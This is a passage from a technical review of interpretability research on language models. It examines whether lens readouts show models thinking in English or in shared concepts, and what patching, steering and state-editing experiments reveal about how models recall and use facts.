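A toy example shows how the explanations overlap. Suppose a state has two numbers. The first measures how strongly the state represents the euro, and the second marks the language, positive for English and negative for Japanese. The output row for "euro" is (3, 1) and the row for ユーロ is (2, −1).

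| State | Score for "euro" | Score for ユーロ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), no language | 3 | 2 |
| (1, −1), marked as Japanese | 2 | 3 |

The first state has no language part, but the lens still ranks "euro" first because the English word's row in the output matrix has the larger concept part. The later layers only have to add the language. Wendler and colleagues propose a "concept space" for Llama-2 that works this way, and they attribute the English advantage to the model's mostly English training. In that case, the preference for English lies in the output matrix, which is part of both the model and the lens.

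Their evidence is a measure called *token energy*, which compares a state's alignment with the vocabulary to the alignment of the vocabulary's own vectors with each other:

E(h)² = mean cos²(h, u) / mean cos²(u, u′)

Here u and u′ range over the rows of the output matrix. When the largest Llama-2, which has 80 layers, was translating into Chinese, the lens gave English words high probability from about layer 41 to layer 70. Token energy stayed at around 20% in those layers and rose to 30% only in the model's last ten layers, where the lens switched to Chinese. If the model had represented the English word the way it represents a word it is about to output, token energy should have risen earlier.

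Low energy favours shared concepts over a literal translation, but it shows only that most of the state lies outside the directions that affect token scores. That part of the state could hold context, the target language, or some internal form of the English word.

### Do single tokens explain it?

When Wendler and colleagues had Llama-2 repeat a word, Chinese was the only one of four languages to rise together with English, and tokenisation may explain why. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones. Estonian doesn't fit this pattern, because it overtook English in the middle layers, as Chinese did, even though only one of its 99 words was a single token. But the scoring accepts any token that can begin the word, so short fragments may have inflated the Estonian result.

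Schut and colleagues report how each model's tokeniser splits the Chinese versions of their target words. We can compare the models by setting these splits beside the earlier figures for Mandarin words that passed through English.

| Model | Chinese target words that are single tokens | Average tokens per word | Mandarin words that pass through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 50 of 64 | 1.41 | 71% |
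| Aya-23-35B | 47 of 64 | 1.47 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35 of 64 | 1.80 | 55% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0 of 64 | 3.52 | 69% |

Gemma and Aya split Chinese words almost equally often, but their shares differ by 30 points. Gemma and Mixtral have nearly the same share despite very different tokenisers. Tokenisation therefore can't be the main reason these models differ, although the target words are only a rough guide to the words the models wrote.

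### One state, two languages

The text used to fit a lens can have a much larger effect. *Sparse Readout Prism* compares Jacobian lenses fitted on English, Chinese and German text on the same hidden states. For one Qwen3.5-9B state from a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave 伦敦.

In Ministral-3-8B, Jacobian lenses fitted on English and Chinese text had different top tokens on 64% to 100% of 80 prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on only 1% to 10%. In Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80%. An English word from a Jacobian lens is therefore poor evidence that the model is working in English, although Anthropic's researchers had interpreted such words that way for a Chinese prompt. This result doesn't directly affect the measurements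 by Wendler, Schut, Lu and their colleagues, because they used the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted on any text.

To find out whether the two lenses at least agree on content, the study breaks each token's output row w into a sum of shared features:

w ≈ μ + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here μ is the average row, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ is how much of it the row contains. The rows for "London" and 伦敦 can contain the same feature, and in that example one feature contributed most to both scores. In Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had the same dominant feature on 26% of prompts at the earliest layer tested and on 75% five layers later. In Ministral, the range was 44% to 78%. The announcement of *Sparse Readout Prism* reported 77 of 80 prompts, but the current version has no English–Chinese result that high.

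Some of this agreement comes from prompts where both lenses gave the same word. Where the top tokens differed, the dominant feature was the same in 44% of Qwen cases and about 60% of Ministral cases. This moderately supports shared concepts and shows that a reading can change language while much of its content stays the same.

Bayazit and colleagues compared the logit lens with the tuned lens and with a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. For each layer, this method fits one cluster per language to hidden states from text in that language, then calculates which cluster a new state most probably belongs to. On exam questions in many languages, the logit lens gave English far more probability than the other two did. In Llama-3.1, the clusters already favoured the prompt's language at layers where the logit lens still strongly favoured English.

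Both alternatives have their own biases. The tuned lens tends to hide an English stage because of its training goal. The clusters may reflect that the prompt was in Turkish, even if the answer in the state lies closest to an English word. So the logit lens gives English a larger role than the other instruments do, but their disagreement doesn't show which language, if any, the model uses.

### Moving a concept from one language to another

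Patching avoids the problem because the researcher reads the model's final output and doesn't have to identify the language of a hidden state. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2 7B on two translation prompts. One asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the same position in the second, one layer at a time.

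| Layer of the patch | Typical output | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Nothing |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian | The language |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian | The language and the concept |

The end of the prompt thus receives the output language several layers before it receives the concept. To move only the concept, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, which corresponds to the entity state, replacing its state at a chosen layer and all later ones. The model then gave "book" in Chinese if the replacement began by layer 15. When it began later, the end of the prompt had already received the original word.

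Their main test was to average. Suppose a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Over k languages, the average is

mean state = z(concept) + (1/k) Σ z(language)

and the concept survives intact. If each language had its own representation of "book", the average would be a muddle. They averaged states from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words for the same concept. The model still translated the result into Chinese, with a higher probability than when they used a single German prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such gain. Five other models also improved with the average over languages. One of the five averaged words was the Chinese word itself, which may explain part of the gain in the main experiment.

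Dumas and colleagues also inserted the averaged states into a prompt that asks for definitions. Llama-2's definitions were about as close to dictionary entries as those it wrote for a typed word, or closer.

These results are strong evidence against separate representations for each language, but they don't rule out English as the common code. If the model turned all five words into some internal form of the English "book", their average would be that form too, and the experiment would give the same result.

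### An early push towards English

*Language Defaults Before Content* reports patching evidence that English has a special role in the model as well as in the lens. The researchers took final-position states from prompts that asked Gemma-3-4B for an English translation and inserted them into prompts that asked for another language. Inserting them before layer 15 of 34 had almost no effect, but by layer 16 most outputs switched to English. A state from an unrelated sentence caused the switch just as well, so the state carried a language rather than a particular answer.

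Content became transferable one layer later. On a four-option reading test, inserting the state from a correctly answered version of the same question gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Inserting states from other questions left accuracy at about chance.

The switch is unsurprising because the inserted states came from prompts that asked for English. It matters more that the model did not settle on a specific language other than English until around layer 24. A middle-layer reading of "euro" could therefore combine a shared concept with a general bias towards English, without the model having translated anything.

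### Steering and blending

Schut and colleagues tested whether vectors made from English sentences influence the model more than vectors made from other languages. Much as Lu and colleagues did for translation, they took the difference between the model's states for sentences about a topic, such as animals, and its states for contrasting text, then added this vector to the model's states as it wrote. They counted a trial as successful if the output contained the target word and remained coherent. English vectors generally worked best. Even when the prompt and output were in another language, they worked better than vectors made from that language.

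Schut and colleagues conclude that the models choose their content words in a space centred on English, because in a universal space all languages should work equally well. This assumes that vectors from different languages are equally good estimates of the topic. The models have seen far more English, and English words break into fewer tokens, so an English vector could be a cleaner estimate of a shared concept. The result suggests that English has some advantage inside the model, which the lens explanation alone doesn't predict, but it doesn't show whether the model translates through English or uses concepts shared across languages.

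They also blended the states of two versions of a fact, for example the capital of Canada in Dutch and in English:

h(α) = α h(Dutch) + (1 − α) h(English)

As α changed, accuracy stayed between the levels for the two languages, and the answer's language shifted, with a tendency towards English. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared representation. This is weaker evidence than the averaging experiment, because if both states already lead to "Ottawa", a mixture of them may do so too, even if they have little in common.

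### Which steps of recall depend on the language

Translating a word doesn't require the model to recall a fact about it. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) applied patching to factual recall in three multilingual models, using facts that the models answered correctly. The patched state always came from the final position of an English prompt. The table lists the informative kinds of output from the two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM.

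| State taken from | Inserted into | Output | What the state carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "Berlin" | The relation, but not the answer |
| "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" ("The official language of France is") | "París", in Spanish | The relation, but not the language |
| "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" ("The capital of Germany is") | "Berlin", in English | The relation and the language, but not the answer |

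So the end of the prompt first receives the relation, then the output language, then the answer. In the last row, a request formed in English gets the right capital from the Spanish name "Alemania", which is the most direct evidence that entity states are largely shared between languages. In the third model, mT5, the relation and the language arrive at about the same depth, so the experiment couldn't separate them.

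The final step seems to depend on the language. If the model retrieved an answer first and chose its language afterwards, the patch in the last row should have produced "París", the English prompt's answer in Spanish, at some layers. This rarely happened. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the language is already set when the model extracts the answer.

That is weaker evidence against a late translation step in these models than it appears. The inserted states came from English prompts, where the model has nothing to translate, so they can't show whether the model goes through English when the prompt is in Spanish. Another of the study's findings is consistent with a translation step. In most languages other than English, MLP layers often produced the answer without attention having produced it first. The study counted only answers in the output language, so if attention had produced "London"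 and an MLP had turned it into "Londres", the study would have credited only the MLP.

XGLM and EuroLLM were also trained on a more balanced mix of languages than the Llama model in which Lu and colleagues found a late conversion from English. Both descriptions could therefore be right for their own models. Zhong and colleagues similarly found that Japanese-trained models had a different pivot from Llama-2.

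### Concepts or English words?

Bias in the lens affects how often English appears, but it can't explain the patching results, which don't depend on a lens. Overall, the evidence best fits representations that are largely shared across languages but lean towards English, more in some models than in others. So when the lens gives "euro" for an entity's state in a Japanese prompt, that is better evidence of the state's content than of its language.

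It is still unclear whether the shared code is neutral or a form of English, partly because most of the tests used simple concepts that have a common word in every language. Ambiguous English words would test this better. For example, French has separate words for a river bank (*rive*) and a bank that holds money (*banque*). If a model translates *rive* into Spanish through the English word "bank", it should sometimes produce the Spanish word for a financial bank. If it uses a shared concept of a river's edge, that mistake should be no more common than other errors.

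## Does changing what is read change what the model says?

A method can correctly read a fact from a part of the hidden state that the model doesn't use. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first number in the toy state for Spain, (2, 1). A probe that uses the second number could be right about every country, yet changing that number would never change the model's answers. Editing the state can test whether the model uses the part being read. If replacing the part that reads as "euro" with one that reads as "yen" makes the model say that Spain uses the yen, that part affects the answer. The fact may still be stored elsewhere, because the later layers could be doing much of the recall.

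### Blocking attention from the name

The bluntest edit is to block the attention that carries information from "Spain" to the last position in the prompt. Geva and colleagues did this by setting the attention scores from the last position to the subject's tokens to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. They blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive the relation first and the information about the subject later.

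The same study also tested whether attention carries the answer itself to the last position. In 68.2% of GPT-2 prompts, the attention update there had the model's answer as its top token in at least one layer. Blocking attention to all the subject's tokens reduced this to 30.2%. Blocking attention to only the subject's last token reduced it to 37.7%, so most of the drop comes from losing access to the entity state at that token.

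This shows that the answer depends on something at the name. But blocking removes everything the name could contribute, including which country it is. A model that carried only "Spain" to the end of the prompt and recalled the currency at that position would also fail. The method may also understate the dependence, since information about the subject can move to other words in earlier layers and reach the end of the prompt from there.

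### Heads that supply the same fact whatever the question

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined what individual attention heads deliver, mainly in the open model Pythia-2.8b. A head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could calculate how much each token adds to a word's score through that head. Leaving out normalisation,

contribution of token j to a word = u · (Aⱼ W hⱼ)

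Here u is the word's row in the unembedding matrix, Aⱼ is the attention weight on token j, hⱼ is that token's state, and W is the head's fixed matrix.

They call a head a *subject head* for a relation if the subject's tokens contribute, on average, more than ten times as much to the right answer as the relation's tokens do. These heads supply the same attributes whichever relation the prompt contains. For example, one still promotes "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Another supplies several facts about a country at once, including its currency and cities. *Relation heads* instead promote many countries or many sports, largely regardless of the subject.

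The right answer gets the highest score because the heads' contributions add up. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the scores of "Madrid" and "euro" whenever the prompt mentions Spain, and the relation heads add 2 to "euro" and "yen" whenever the question is about a currency. "Euro" then scores 4, while "Madrid" and "yen" score 2 each. An attribute can therefore be in the entity state, and even reach the end of the prompt, when the model is answering a different question.

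Most of this evidence comes from adding up direct contributions, which leaves out any effect a head has through later layers. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small hand-written dataset and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens.

### Running an LRE backwards

An LRE predicts the answer from the entity state, so inverting it shows how to change the state to get a different answer. Hernandez and colleagues used this to edit GPT-J. If o is the final state for the current answer and o′ is the final state for the desired one, the edit is

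Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is a pseudoinverse of the LRE's matrix W. It gives the smallest change in s that W turns into the desired change in o. In the toy LRE for currency, W halves the first number and drops the second. Spain's output is (1, 3) and Japan's is (−1, 3), so the desired change is (−2, 0) and Δs is (−4, 0). Adding this to Spain's state gives (−2, 1), which is Japan's state.

Hernandez and colleagues found that such edits redirected the answer about as reliably as copying in the whole state of a subject with the desired attribute. This doesn't prove that the state represents the currency separately, as the toy example shows. The edit was meant to change the currency, but it also lowers the score of "Madrid" from 4 to −4, because it has turned the state for Spain into the state for Japan. To find out whether an edit has changed one fact or the whole country, the researcher has to ask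 the edited model other questions about Spain.

### Swapping concepts with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens assigns each word a direction at each layer, the word's row of W_U J(ℓ). In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers used these directions to exchange one concept for another. They put the directions for the old and new words side by side in a matrix V, measure how much of each the state contains, and swap the two amounts:

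c = V†h

h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the hidden state, while leaving the rest of the state unchanged, changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each gave the answer that fitted the new concept 70% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 54% of the time.

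These directions come from derivatives of the model's output, so moving along them will almost certainly change that output. The result is still informative because the model worked out the number of legs instead of outputting "ant". The direction for "ant" might already contain some of the direction for "6". But swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the number.

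The same researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The answers changed to those for China, although the edit contained nothing specific to any of the questions. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps gave the right new answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps worked best where the original word was already strong in the state. When one swap changes several answers correctly, the later layers must be using the state to identify which country to answer about, so the swap is poor evidence that the original state contained the facts about France.

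In another experiment, the researchers averaged states, without using the lens, to get a vector for each unstated concept, much as a simple probe would. They split this vector into a part that 25 lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of 90 answers. Swapping the larger remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when the researchers stopped later layers from rebuilding the concept along the lens directions. A trained probe could therefore be reading a concept mostly from parts of the state that have little influence on the answer.

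It is less clear whether answering a one-step question, such as one about Spain's currency, depends on these directions. When the researchers removed the ten strongest at each token over a range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell, to nearly zero for the widest range. They list one-step recall among the tasks the model can still do, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, held up. But scores on TriviaQA, which requires the model to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku model. This may be because recognising an answer among options depends less on these directions than recalling it does.

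### Readable but unused

Whether the model uses a reading can depend on the question. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Franc" instead of "Peseta" when asked for the matching currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The swap didn't change the passage's tokens, so the model could still take the language from there.

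In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) found a similar case in factual recall in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the Jacobian lens ranks "Texas" among its top five words at "Dallas" from about layer 6, and again at the last token from layer 23. They swapped the state for another at each of these positions, and did the same with countries for cities outside the United States. The table shows how often, at the best layer, the model then gave the capital of the new state or country.

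| Position and direction of the swap | US cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| City name, Jacobian lens | 92% | 98% |
| City name, logit lens | 38% | 25% |
| Last token, Jacobian lens | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Replacing "Texas" with "California" at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". This is unusually direct evidence that an entity state can hold an attribute the model uses, because the edit targets the attribute rather than the city's name. Swapping the city itself, Dallas for Oakland, worked less often (65% for US cities and 85% for the others).

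The evidence has two limits. The model may have retrieved "Texas" because the prompt mentions "the state containing" before the name. The swap also adds the new word at four times the strength of the old one, so "California" might override whatever was there. Removing "Texas" without adding anything would test whether the model's answer depends on it.

At the last token, "Texas" was just as readable, but swapping it for another state rarely made the model answer with that state's capital. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't use the word there. But the swap did affect the output on the Dallas question, where the model answered "California". Such a strong edit may have suppressed the capital, so the result is weaker evidence that the model didn't use "Texas" at that position.

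They also found the opposite mismatch, where the model uses a word that the lens can't read. For antonyms, copying in the whole state of another word changed the answer 80% of the time, but a Jacobian-lens swap succeeded for only one pair in 100. At these words, the lens mostly showed formatting symbols in the early layers. Even for a country's capital, the swap worked 73% of the time, compared with 99% for copying the whole state. In these one-step tasks, every edit at the name stopped working after layer 21 or 22, by which point later tokens had already received the information. A failed edit may therefore mean that the direction or the layer was wrong, rather than that the model doesn't use the content.

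### Edits that aim at the output

Banayeeanzade and colleagues use iLens to calculate a new edit for each prompt. They let S(h) be the log-odds that the model's next word will be a chosen word, computed from the state h with everything before that position cut off. If g is the gradient of S with respect to h, and S* is the log-odds they want, the edit is

h′ = h + (S* − S(h)) g / (‖g‖² + ε)

where ε is a small constant. They first push the old word towards a probability of 1%, then push the new word towards 99%. Finally, they return the edited state to the ordinary model and check its output.

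For each layer, they average the rise in how often the new word is among the top ten outputs and the fall in how often the old word is. Their score is the mean over layers. The table gives the results for two-step questions, in percentage points. "Same rule" means they applied the formula above to another lens.

| Model | iLens | Jacobian lens, same rule | Jacobian lens, swap | Logit lens, same rule |
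|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1 | 26.1 | 14.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.2 | 21.9 | 16.2 | 20.9 |
| Gemma3-12B | 9.5 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| OLMo3-7B | 54.8 | 22.4 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 40.8 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 8.8 |

iLens gave the strongest edits in all five models, but the methods had different targets. The iLens gradient aims at the model's answer at the end of the prompt, while the other two gradients aim at what the lens reads at the edited token. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues aimed iLens at the edited token as well, its edits became weaker. The low scores for the Jacobian-lens swap also don't contradict Anthropic's 70%, because here the researchers edited one layer at a time, whereas Anthropic's swaps covered every token.

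A stronger edit is not necessarily better evidence about what the state represented. The gradient finds whatever change would make the model say a given word on this prompt. If the state influences the answer at all, such a change usually exists, even if the state never represented the old word. A direction fixed in advance is a stricter test.

### Repairing two-step questions

An edit can also correct an answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues looked for two-step questions, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", where Vicuna 13B could answer each step separately. Of 1,104 questions they generated, 46 qualified. They ran the model on the description of the company, took the state at the description's last token, and inserted it at the end of "The current CEO of". The later layers could then process the prompt with the company already identified.

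This answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 19.57% when the model answered unaided and 35.71% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". The corrected answers suggest that the model had often computed which company was meant, or enough to identify it, but too late or in the wrong place for the second step.

The comparison strongly favours patching. Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a hit for any pair of source and insertion layers, which allows 1,600 attempts in a 40-layer model. They had similarly accepted a hit at any layer in their comparison with a probe. They also knew where each question divided into its two steps, because they had built the questions that way. The step-by-step prompt had one attempt, limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room to write out steps. Its score of 35.71% doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 46, so they apparently scored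 it on a different number of questions. They present the repair as a proof of concept, not as a rival to step-by-step prompting.

### Where a behaviour is visible and where it can be changed

The components that are easiest to read are not always the best places to edit, which suggests that the model doesn't simply use whatever is most readable. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested this for toxic language with OmniLens, a set of trained lenses that covers six types of component in each layer. In an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the correlation between how visible toxicity was in a component type and how much editing it helped was −0.43. Editing the MLP outputs, where toxicity was least visible, reduced the model's toxicity the most, while editing the MLP inputs, where it was highly visible, made the model more toxic. With only six types, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance,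 but the MLP results are a clear counterexample to the idea that more readable components are better to edit.

Their result for facts is more favourable to readouts. To help models with two-step questions, they added the missing intermediate information to the hidden state at one layer, which they chose using a lens. At a deliberately strong setting, editing this layer gave 61% of the largest possible improvement in the 8-billion-parameter model and 82% in a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 34% and 66% when they always edited the last layer. The lens was therefore a useful but imperfect guide to where to edit.

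Geva and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who found that they could change a fact by editing a model's weights outside the places where tracing methods locate the fact. If edits in several places can change the same fact, a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.
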